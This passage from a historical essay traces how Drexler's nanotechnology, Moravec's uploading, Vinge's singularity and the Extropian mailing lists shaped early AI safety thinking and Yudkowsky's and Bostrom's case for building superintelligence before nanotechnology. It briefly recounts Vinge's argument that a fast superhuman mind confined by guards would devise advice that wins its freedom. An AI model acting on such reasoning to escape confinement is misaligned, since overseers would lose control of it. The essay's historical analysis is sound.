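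Moravec replied that people are like messages. A sentence printed in a thousand books is still one sentence, and two fresh copies of a person are one person in two places. They become two people only as their lives diverge. Destroying either copy immediately would therefore kill nobody, but destroying one after a year would be murder. He thought that if people with recent backups still feared death, the fear was an instinct left over from the time when each person had only one body.

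This resolves the logical problem, but it compares a person to a sentence, which has no interest in what happens to it. The copy chosen for destruction presumably wants to live, and knowing about the copy in Rome will not comfort it. Calling its fear an outdated instinct does not show that the fear is mistaken.

The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a better answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He granted that the traveller cannot be identical to two people, but denied that this matters. He argued that people should care about whether somebody in the future will be linked to them by memory, intention and character, and two people can both have those links. It would be strange to regard having two successors as equivalent to death when having one counts as survival. Parfit's view implies that nobody's survival, even from one day to the next, involves anything deeper than these links, which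 many people find hard to accept.

Moravec's slow surgery seems to avoid the problem only because there is never a second person. If the surgeon kept the removed tissue alive and put it back together, the original brain would wake up in one bed and the machine in another, and the same problem would arise as in the case of Paris and Rome. Whether the patient survives can hardly depend on what the surgeon does with the removed tissue.

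John Filiss, a hostile critic of technology, wrote in *Uploading* that the process destroys an individual and substitutes a "reasonable facsimile", which would make it an unintentionally perfect way to wipe out the human race. He also quoted a later essay in which Moravec accepted that minds of great understanding might no longer be human in any sense. If a person is a pattern, a change that large would produce a different person.

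Drexler largely avoids this dispute. He too thought that memory and personality are patterns held in matter, but his patients wake up with their own repaired brains, which a believer in body identity can accept. The two men also disagreed about the dead. Moravec imagined a computer made from a neutron star that would simulate the whole surface of the Earth, run history backwards and forwards, and let people out of the simulation. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, quotes the passage at length. By Moravec's description, the simulator would produce many plausible pasts, with no way to determine which of them had happened. It would therefore produce people who might have lived, so Drexler's point about the ashes still stands.

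### Where brain emulation stands

No instrument can read the state of every nerve cell in a living brain, as the robot surgeon's hand does. Researchers map dead tissue instead. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each cell from slice to slice. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about half a billion connections, along with recordings from some 75,000 of the neurons made while the mouse watched videos. The images of the mouse tissue took up about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger than that sample, so the same method would produce about two million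 petabytes.

A wiring map can be enough to predict some behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the fly map by giving every neuron the same simple firing rule. It correctly predicted which cells respond to the taste of sugar and trigger feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly's body. The model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which does much of the leg control, so existing software had to generate much of the movement. These models also leave out most of what happens when a fly learns, and a person uploaded without the ability to form new memories would survive only in a limited sense.

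Computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion instructions a second, and a single graphics chip now exceeds that. He calculated how many instructions a program needs to do the retina's job and scaled up to the whole brain. His estimate therefore assumes efficient programs for every part of the brain, which nobody knows how to write. Simulating each connection separately would take far more computing power. Capable AI has arrived before any way for people to join the machines, which is the outcome Moravec hoped to avoid.

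### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Moravec retold the plot of *True Names*, Vinge's 1981 novella about an old woman who writes programs to replace each mental ability she loses to senility. Vinge relied on Moravec's *Mind Children* for his estimates of computing power.

In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, Vinge argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a singularity as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This was already a problem for fiction writers like him, he wrote, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, which Strange Horizons' *Vernor Vinge* dates to 1986, travellers return from suspended time to find everyone else gone, and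 never learn whether humanity died or became something greater.

Ten years after the *Omni* piece, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are awake and cleverer than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
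- Biologists might improve the human brain.

He thought the third route was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had also hoped it would be safer, but came to doubt this because enhancing a few individuals could create a sinister elite, and because people have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition that a newly designed mind might lack.

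Vinge believed that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned such advances would only ensure that somebody else made them first. Drexler had rejected national bans for much the same reason. Vinge conceded that the singularity might be impossible, because single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the power of computers would level off well short of the brain's.

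Vinge disagreed with Drexler about whether people could control superintelligent machines. Drexler hoped to confine them or bind them with rules. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by guards who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Each day for the guards would give the prisoners about 2,700 years to devise helpful advice that would also lead to their freedom. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

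Even this prisoner is only what Vinge called weakly superhuman, a human-like mind running fast. A dog's mind running fast for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight, and Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to differ from ours in a similar way. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that we can no more imagine events after the Singularity than a flatworm can imagine opera.

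Strongly superhuman minds would still have to obey the physical laws on which Drexler based his forecasts. But Vinge thought we could not foresee what such minds would want, and we can learn little about that from the limits of their machines.

### Would replacement be a loss?

All four writers thought of the mind as something matter does, and none accepted present human limits, including death, as permanent. They disagreed about what people should hope for once free of those limits.

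Drexler counted displacement by thinking machines among the dangers of nanotechnology, while Moravec regarded much the same event as children outgrowing their parents. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he admitted that robots could rather quickly "displace us from existence", but called them humanity's best hope for a long future. He wrote that people should give the robots every advantage and "bow out" when humans had nothing more to contribute, perhaps after a comfortable retirement. FM-2030, who was glad to be a transhuman, saw transhumans as a stage on the way to something else.

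Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the worst outcome, since minds like ours might instead survive only as specialised components of larger ones. At best, he thought, humans would become their own successors. But a mind that never grew would start repeating itself after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

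Leithauser, a poet and novelist, thought even immortality might be a kind of extinction, because the knowledge that we will die shapes so much of human life and art. This objection applies less strongly to Drexler's patients, who would live for a very long time. He insisted that they would still die eventually, and they would have the same bodies and families as before.

The comparison with children depends on what the machines are like. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because the children will enjoy their lives and care about some of the same things. Moravec assumed that robots would too, but he did little to show it. Leithauser noticed that *Mind Children* introduces "pleasure" and "pain" as names for two kinds of signal in a robot's software, then drops the quotation marks and treats the signals as real pleasure and pain. If the machines felt nothing, nobody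 would inherit the Earth. If they had feelings but cared about nothing that people care about, they would succeed us only in the way a conquering army succeeds the people it defeats.

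## How did these ideas reach the people who later worked on AI?

Many early followers of Drexler, Moravec and Vinge were students, programmers and science-fiction readers. They met through a study group at MIT, the Foresight Institute, an internet newsgroup, a magazine and an email list. Several of them later founded organisations concerned with AI, and records survive of what a few of these founders had read and whom they argued with.

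### An audience of programmers

According to the encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler*, Drexler founded the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group to discuss how to cope with the opportunities and dangers of the new field. Simson Garfinkel, who later took Drexler's designs to the chemists, was a student at MIT when the group was forming. He remembered handouts full of gears and bearings drawn atom by atom, and noticed that the members were computer scientists, not chemists or physicists. They took it for granted that if these designs failed, others would work. They wanted to discuss how tiny robots would change medicine and war, and what would happen if an army of them got out of control.

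Drexler wrote that many computer scientists were interested in nanotechnology because they are really engineers, who value small, fast, controllable things and are used to technological revolutions. A less flattering explanation is that they knew too little chemistry to see the difficulties. Either way, much of the early audience for nanotechnology already knew something about AI, and was used to machines that follow programs and to products that cost almost nothing to copy.

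In January 1990 the group held a two-day symposium with eleven speakers. Drexler gave the introduction, the Harvard biologist Howard Berg described the rotary motors of bacteria, and Gregory Fahy, who later helped preserve a rabbit's brain, talked about extending life. People far from MIT could read the programme in *MIT NSG IAP program* (josh, 1990), a post to sci.nanotech. This was a discussion group on Usenet, a network of public message boards older than the web. "Josh" was John Storrs Hall, a computer systems architect at Rutgers University, who founded sci.nanotech and moderated it for ten years. Six months before the MIT programme appeared there, *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* (Merkle, 1989) announced an invitation-only meeting at Stanford to the same readers.

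### The Foresight conferences

Drexler had started the Foresight Institute in 1986 with Christine Peterson, then his wife, to prepare the world for nanotechnology. The Loma Prieta earthquake nearly prevented its first conference. It struck ten days before the opening and forced the organisers to move the event from Stanford to a hotel in Palo Alto. Foresight Institute's *1989*, an anniversary account, reports that 150 people attended, from universities and companies on three continents.

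Tracy Handel of DuPont presented a protein designed from scratch, and John Foster of IBM showed how to pin single molecules to a surface. Other speakers discussed the technology's consequences. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, spoke about how to control machines that copy themselves, and the economist Gordon Tullock spoke about the economic effects. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems asked what people could do with a trillion processors and admitted he had trouble imagining it.

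The institute's account of the event is predictably favorable, but later conferences did attract working scientists. MIT Technology Review counted about 300 registered attendees at one of them, more than 120 from universities and government laboratories. Drexler was still unhappy. He told the lunchtime audience that his mentor, Marvin Minsky, had advocated rudeness as a way of advancing science, and then discussed his own critics in turn. The institute also held gatherings where people could speculate more freely, and Nick Bostrom tried out his paper on existential risks at one of these.

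### Home computers, a hostile review and a comic book

In the October 1987 *Editor's Notes* of COMPUTE!, a magazine for home computer owners, editorial director Richard Mansfield told readers that molecular engineering and AI would together produce a "Genie Machine" within twenty years, give or take a decade or two. He cited Minsky's support as evidence that Drexler was not a mystic.

Mansfield repeated Drexler's doubling calculation and added that after a couple of days the replicators would outweigh the solar system. The arithmetic is correct (about 156 doublings, or 43 hours), but he left out the proviso about raw materials. He also conflated the danger of self-replication with that of machine intelligence, writing that the first replicators could make human muscle and mind irrelevant, although a machine can copy itself without being able to think. He did report Drexler's safeguards.

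The critical articles in *Whole Earth Review* in 1990 came about through Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who had ties to Drexler. Brand was an adviser to the Foresight Institute and had helped to sponsor its first conference. When Garfinkel told him that he did not believe in nanotechnology, Brand invited him to explain why. Garfinkel wrote of a "cult of Nanotechnology". Drexler replied that Marx had once said he was not a Marxist, and that he himself might have to say something similar. He told his audiences to be especially critical of any idea called nanotechnology, starting with his own.

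The same year, the science writer Ed Regis published *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a funny and rather affectionate book about people with enormous plans. It covers Drexler, Moravec and Merkle, along with Gerard O'Neill, the founders of the L5 Society and Robert Truax, a rocket engineer who wanted to send people into space cheaply. The book introduced readers to people from many of the groups interested in space colonies, cryonics and longer lives. Bostrom recalls that these groups had often been isolated from one another and had no common worldview.

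### The Extropians

Max More supplied much of the common worldview. Born Max O'Connor, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. The Observer (1995) reported that while there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the cryonics organisation Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity, the problem that Moravec's robot surgeon raises. He chose the name More to remind himself constantly to improve.

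In 1988 More and a friend who called himself Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*. They coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The magazine drew directly on the writers of the 1980s, as the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* shows. The second issue had More's review of *Mind Children*, a column called "Nanotechnology News" and an article co-written by Keith Henson, who had helped to start the L5 Society. Over the magazine's seventeen issues, Hall wrote six articles, and Moravec and Merkle wrote two each.

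More's principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "spontaneous order", the last a libertarian idea that he later replaced with "open society". Drexler's politics were different, since his leading force is hard to reconcile with a general suspicion of central control.

Bostrom dates the Extropy Institute to 1992, while the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates its founding by More and Morrow (whose real surname was Bell) to 1990. Its most important product was the Extropians email list, which the Institute itself dates to 1991. Many people first came across transhumanism there in the mid-1990s. Regulars included Hal Finney, the programmer who had followed Smalley's attacks on Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden. Some members put dates on their expectations, so they can be checked. Bostrom says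 the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but thought the best were well ahead of anything in print.

### September 1998: how fast would it go?

In September 1998, for example, Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, tried to get everyone on the list to examine exactly what Vinge was claiming about the singularity. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) collected a selection of fifteen posts.

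Finney started with the popular comparison that we could no more understand posthumans than an insect can understand us, and pointed out that insects cope with people fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and cockroaches have thrived in our houses without knowing what we are thinking. We might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything else. But insects adapted over a very long time and through a great many deaths, and people might meet a superintelligence only once.

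The list then discussed speed. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress goes faster when the processors doing the thinking run faster, and he had two objections. Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that there might still be too few computers to matter, but that if their total power kept growing, it would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then he would expect something like a doubling every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

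Vinge joined in on 16 September. His basic claim was only that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible within a few years or decades, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. He distinguished three possibilities: no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". People who worry about AI still use the last two terms, for a change too abrupt to react to and a more gradual one. Vinge wrote that his bet would be on a very hard takeoff through large numbers of small linked processors. He thought the second most likely outcome was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

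Hanson conceded, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had expected an argument he could take apart, and concluded that Vinge mostly meant there would be big changes once superhumans arrived. He compared Vinge with Drexler, who had expressed dramatic views in private about how soon nanotechnology would come but, as far as Hanson knew, had never defended them in public.

Hanson quoted the most explicit argument for an explosion from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen. Yudkowsky argued that engineers double the speed of computers about every two years, so once computers do the engineering themselves, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. The loop between AI and assemblers can produce the same shrinking series of intervals.

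Hanson objected that he saw no such link in history between the amount of thinking and the speed of improvement. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without any matching change in how fast computers improved. He added that no one would expect computers to improve twice as fast if the number of computer engineers doubled next year.

He asked whether anybody had figures on the number of researchers. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors had doubled about twenty times in between, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more work than the last. Yudkowsky's series would stop speeding up only if the work doubled each time. With a 15 per cent increase, the doubling times in his series add up to a little under five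 years instead of four.

Hanson's point about hiring is more damaging. Extra engineers get in one another's way, and every new chip has to be made in a factory. Machines that think faster may avoid the first problem, but they would still have to wait for the chips to be made.

Yudkowsky conceded at once that the essay's story illustrated feedback and did not describe a plausible future, partly because it ignored nanotechnology and the possibility of better thinking as well as faster thinking. He relied on Drexler, "who has a Ph.D. in nanotechnology", to show that very fast hardware was possible. He thought that with computing power equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a machine of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. His reason for believing it would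 happen was "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

In 1998 a future founder of AI safety explicitly relied on Drexler's work for one step in his argument that an intelligence explosion would be fast. He had described his own knowledge of nanotechnology as an amateur's, and he took that step on trust.

Damien Sullivan, another member, thought the Singularity might already have happened. He noted that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so companies already do superhuman work. Engineers also use each generation of chips to design the next. This had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become an explosion. Yudkowsky wrote a mock-biblical account of the debate, in which the Singularity reveals itself to each man in the terms of his own profession and no one is swayed "with words they loved not".

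### What Yudkowsky had read

Two months later Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he had read *Great Mambo Chicken* when he was, he thought, ten or eleven. Until then he had met world-changing technology only in science fiction, and Regis's book was his first real introduction to the idea that it might actually be coming. He was born in September 1979 and the book came out in 1990, so the ages fit.

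In a December message, Yudkowsky (1998) listed three books in what he called the correct reading order. The first was *Great Mambo Chicken*, to make a child enthusiastic. The second was Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about minds, mathematics and machines, which had changed Yudkowsky's life at about fourteen. The third was *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories that Yudkowsky read at sixteen. Sullivan had read them in a different order, and Yudkowsky jokingly blamed this for Sullivan not being on his side.

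Even if the message was a joke, it is good evidence of influence, because Yudkowsky named the books himself only a few years after reading them. *Engines of Creation* is not among the three, but Drexler is one of the main figures in Regis's book, so Yudkowsky probably first read about Drexler's ideas there, alongside Moravec's. By the time he read Vinge, he already expected technology to move fast, and he said that a reader without that expectation would probably picture AI as something slow and seventy years away.

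In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to create superintelligence as soon as possible. *Wired* reported in April 2001 that the institute wanted its guidelines for AI to match those the Foresight Institute had drawn up for nanotechnology. This was a direct borrowing, but the two fields face different problems. The Foresight Guidelines list abilities that engineers should leave out of a replicator. Nobody can make a general problem-solver safe in quite that way, because its usefulness depends on its ability to do things its makers did not plan.

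### Bostrom leaves the movement's offices

Members of the list were also discussing Nick Bostrom's ideas in 1998. Mitchell Porter ended the September debate with a set of answers decided by coin toss, one of which was that Bostrom's "singleton thesis" was correct. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, whether a government or a machine.

Early that year Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics could respect, without the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups. Bostrom wrote its long FAQ, and more than fifty people sent comments on it. The association also started a scholarly online journal, later called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which in 2002 published Bostrom's paper on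 existential risks, one of the founding papers of the study of human extinction.

By 2001 Bostrom was teaching at Yale, and the sociologist James Hughes took over much of the organising. The association had about 3,000 members by 2005. That year Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Drexler would later work. There Bostrom could raise the transhumanist movement's questions with philosophers who had never heard of the Extropians.

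### Two inventions of "artificial general intelligence"

Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. It need not be conscious, as long as it can do tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. The phrase came from within this tradition, since Gubrud wrote the paper for a Foresight conference and cited Moravec on the growth of computing power and Vinge on the singularity.

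The term "AGI" spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011) explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later, although the two men worked near each other in Maryland.

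On this evidence, Legg independently reinvented the phrase. Goertzel had his own ties to the transhumanists. In *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, he and Shapira discuss the Extropians and SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started later, as an early community of AGI enthusiasts. If these groups passed anything to Legg, it was an interest in the subject.

### Thiel, the summits and DeepMind

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began funding the Singularity Institute in the mid-2000s. In May 2006 he moderated the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford. Drexler, Peterson, More, Bostrom, Hofstadter and Yudkowsky all spoke there, so the audience could hear most of the people in this history in one day. The institute held more summits roughly every year until 2012.

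Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer from London, spoke at the summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to an article carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he was nervous and faltered as he began to describe what he wanted to build, before he could say "AGI". He, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind the same year. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became one of its first large investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.

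The funding is easier to trace than the ideas. Hassabis had studied how the brain remembers and imagines, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on mathematical definitions of machine intelligence. DeepMind became known for neural networks that taught themselves to play Atari games by trial and error, and nothing in that method comes from Drexler or Moravec. But few investors in 2010 wanted to hear about AGI, and the summits gave DeepMind's founders an audience that was interested in it.

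## Why did some futurists want superintelligence before nanotechnology?

When Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, largely because he was afraid of nanotechnology. He expected somebody to build assemblers within about fifteen years, and he thought this would lead to a war that could kill everyone. He believed only a mind smarter than ours could prevent this, so he wanted AI to be built before assemblers.

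Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel also thought that AI could protect people from nanotechnology, but they felt less urgency than Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later decided that AI was the greater danger and that hurrying to build it had been a mistake.

### Yudkowsky's messages of 1999

In January 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians email list that active shields, Drexler's proposed defence, were "a pipe dream". He thought they might stop malfunctioning assemblers but expected military replicators to beat them every time. The only "halfway sane" analysis he had seen was Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and war. Gubrud argued that nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unnoticed and better suited to a first strike, so threats of retaliation would not keep the peace. He proposed international inspection. Yudkowsky agreed about the danger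 but thought humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI", which he planned to pursue through an open-source project on the scale of Linux.

Billy Brown, another member of the list, argued that even an all-out nuclear war would set industry back only a couple of decades, after which people could still reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky doubted that they would do better the second time, because he guessed that the means of making nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet.

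His best-known figures come from a message of 25 March 1999. It survives in the list's archive in a reply by a member called den Otter, who quoted it the same day. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", and gave these dates:

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
| War fought with nanotechnology | 2003 | before 2015 |
| A self-improving AI surpasses people | 2006 | 2020 |
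| A human being becomes superintelligent | 2025 | 2040 |

The 30 per cent is his estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival, and he gave no separate figure for nanotechnology. But on the dates he considered realistic, the war would come at least five years before the AI, which was why he was not "picky" about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

Unlike Yudkowsky, den Otter thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but thought nobody could predict or resist a Power, the list's word for a vastly superhuman mind. He wanted to escape to Mars and delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

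Yudkowsky answered a few hours later. He put the chance of a future with neither nanotechnology nor Powers at close to zero. A Power might turn out to be benevolent, he wrote, but "ravenous goo" would certainly eat you. He argued that if Powers were hostile, the first one would allow no others, and den Otter had at most a one in a hundred chance of becoming it. Yudkowsky concluded that, almost regardless of how likely AI was to be hostile, the best choice was to create an AI Power as fast as possible.

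When they resumed the argument in July, Den Otter pointed out that if nanotechnology was possible by 2015 and AI by 2020, there would still be five years in which nanotechnology could wipe out civilisation. He also argued that people could hide from nanotechnology, and perhaps fight it, but could do neither against a superhuman AI, so a mistake with AI would be harder to survive. His argument does not depend on his selfish motives.

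Yudkowsky's deadline was strict partly because he expected virtually everything Drexler had ever written about to exist within a year of the first assembler, as he wrote in a passage that den Otter quoted in August. This is close to Drexler's claim for design-ahead. If the machines improved gradually instead, people would have years to build defences, and there would be no single date by which AI had to arrive.

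### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a full strategy to the list, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the document itself, said that 2005 would be better. He did not think either date was the most likely, but estimated that AI would have to arrive by then to beat more destructive technologies.

He worked out the deadline with a measure he called "Current Rate No Singularity", the date at which a technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies came first. The reasoning went like this:

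1. *Wired* had quoted Drexler in 1995 as predicting nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky adjusted this for later news and guessed that there was an even chance of it by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments.
2. At the current rate, AI would arrive in 2020 and uploading in 2040.
3. Uploading was about thirty years too late and hard to speed up, so it could not win the race.
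4. AI was only about ten years too late, and money and programmers could speed it up. AI therefore had to arrive by 2010.

So the target date for AI came from a forecast about molecular machinery that began with a single remark by Drexler. Yudkowsky called his numbers best guesses and did not explain where most of them came from. The Plan is unusually direct evidence of Drexler's influence. In it, Yudkowsky also wrote that he aspired "to be the Drexler of transhuman AI".

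He proposed to build a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make further improvements, until it surpasses people. He considered Lenat's EURISKO the best existing example. Volunteers would write the basic architecture as open-source software. He thought AI was naturally suited to working on source code, so businesses would pay for it as a tool that found bugs and made programming cheaper. An industry would then improve the software, and the final program would run on rented supercomputers.

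The seed AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", which left the most important decision to the machine.

Yudkowsky also had a plan in case nanotechnology came first. Engineers would design survival stations in advance, ready for launch into space before anyone had military nanotechnology. Each would sustain life indefinitely and hold enough people to grow into a society. He thought this would be enough, because if anyone survived, somebody would eventually write an AI.

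Yudkowsky thought the best fallback was a "brute-force" seed AI, which programmers would design beforehand and run as soon as nanotechnology produced much faster computers. His model was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of moves. In a message of March 2000, Yudkowsky estimated that he would need at least 10¹⁷ operations a second, and probably 10²¹. The larger figure would give a mind with a hundred times human capacity, running at a hundred times human speed. He told a correspondent who was trying to prevent nanowar that this was hopeless in the long run, and that the aim should be to delay such a war until a couple of years after the first nanocomputers.

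This fallback required him to want faster progress on part of the technology he feared. It also relied on computing power to make up for gaps in the programmers' understanding, so they would have had little idea what the resulting mind would do.

His two other fallbacks were weaker. One was to enhance human brains with tiny devices, but he admitted that weapons would probably come sooner, since a device that works safely inside the body is much harder to make. The other was for somebody to store knowledge of AI in Australia or in a time capsule, in case the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, to give AI a head start when civilisation recovered.

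Within a year Yudkowsky added a note that much of the Plan was obsolete, because a small private team might be able to write the seed AI without an industry behind it. The expected dates changed little. In October 2000 the Singularity Institute guessed on its first website that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. It also expected an AI built to its own design to be friendly.

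### Bostrom's ordering argument

Bostrom gave a calmer version of the argument in his 2002 paper on existential risks, as part of his case for influencing the order in which technologies arrive. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. If it came first, it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first.

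He allowed one main exception. If it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading people rather than by writing an artificial mind, developing nanotechnology first might be better, because it would make uploading much easier.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the argument most clearly. If superintelligence comes first, people may avoid the risk from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, they face both risks in turn. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Taking care can cause delay, and the paper does not settle how much delay to accept for the sake of care. Bostrom took the danger of a badly designed superintelligence seriously, and gave the example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because somebody gave it the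 wrong goal.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were in contact through the same small circle. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, Yudkowsky's co-founder, and in his 2003 paper he cited Yudkowsky on giving an AI a friendly goal. Bostrom had therefore probably encountered Yudkowsky's version of the ordering argument, but this does not show that he took the argument from Yudkowsky.

Kurzweil also looked to friendly AI as protection against runaway replicators, and his film *The Singularity Is Near* (2010) has a story along those lines. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil (2006) argued that a nanotechnological immune system would itself have to replicate to keep up with increasingly sophisticated attackers. Bill Joy had objected that such a system would be dangerous too, and a capable AI running it might reduce that danger. But Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted nanotechnology around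 2025 and human-level AI around 2029, so by his own dates the AI would arrive about four years too late to oversee the first shields.

Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and many robots at its command. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until people understood them better, and would hand over control within two hundred years. This would restrain nanotechnology without an immediate intelligence explosion. But the Nanny would need sound goals from the start, and it would have more power than any government has had.

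Some people who feared nanotechnology did not want to race to build superintelligence first. In 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a piece carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, expected molecular manufacturing within ten years and did not claim to know whether AI would come first. It called for plans to manage the technology worldwide. Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, had just told *New Scientist* that he expected a singularity in less than ten years.

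### When does hurrying help?

A simple model shows what the ordering argument depends on. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these risks. Suppose that after nanotechnology arrives there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it kills everyone, and that people live with it for ten years before they have superintelligence. Their chance of surviving the ten years is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

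Suppose nanotechnology comes first and has a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, and superintelligence then has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of surviving both is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, so the overall risk is 58 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, and one that does not kill everyone can make nanotechnology safe, the overall risk is 30 per cent.

This comparison assumes that AI is equally dangerous either way. But the way to make AI come first is to hurry, and people in a hurry may skip the work that would make it safe. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made a similar point about rival developers racing to build such an AI, who might leave themselves no time for safety. If hurrying doubles the AI risk, AI first becomes slightly worse than nanotechnology first:

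| What happens | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from AI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first, then careful AI | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| AI first, and hurrying adds no risk | none | 30% | 30% |
| AI first, but hurrying doubles the AI risk | none | 60% | 60% |
| People hurry, but nanotechnology still comes first | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Nanotechnology never arrives, careful AI | none | 30% | 30% |

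The fourth row shows den Otter's objection. Yudkowsky's own realistic dates put nanotechnology before superintelligence, and people who rush to build superintelligence but still get nanotechnology first face both dangers at their worst. The last row shows the case in which there was no real deadline. Rushing then gains nothing, and if it doubles the AI risk, it adds 30 points of risk.

Nobody in 2000 could know whether nanotechnology would arrive on time. Let *q* be the chance that it arrives ten years before careful AI could. The risk of going slowly is then about 30 + 28*q* per cent. If hurrying raises the AI risk from 30 to 45 per cent but guarantees that AI arrives first, it lowers the total risk only if *q* is more than about 53 per cent. The case for haste therefore needed a confident forecast of nanotechnology as well as the argument that superintelligence should come first.

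More generally, let *n* be the risk from nanotechnology before AI arrives, *a* the risk from careful AI and *h* the risk from hurried AI. Hurrying is better when

*h* < *a* + *n*(1 − *a*).

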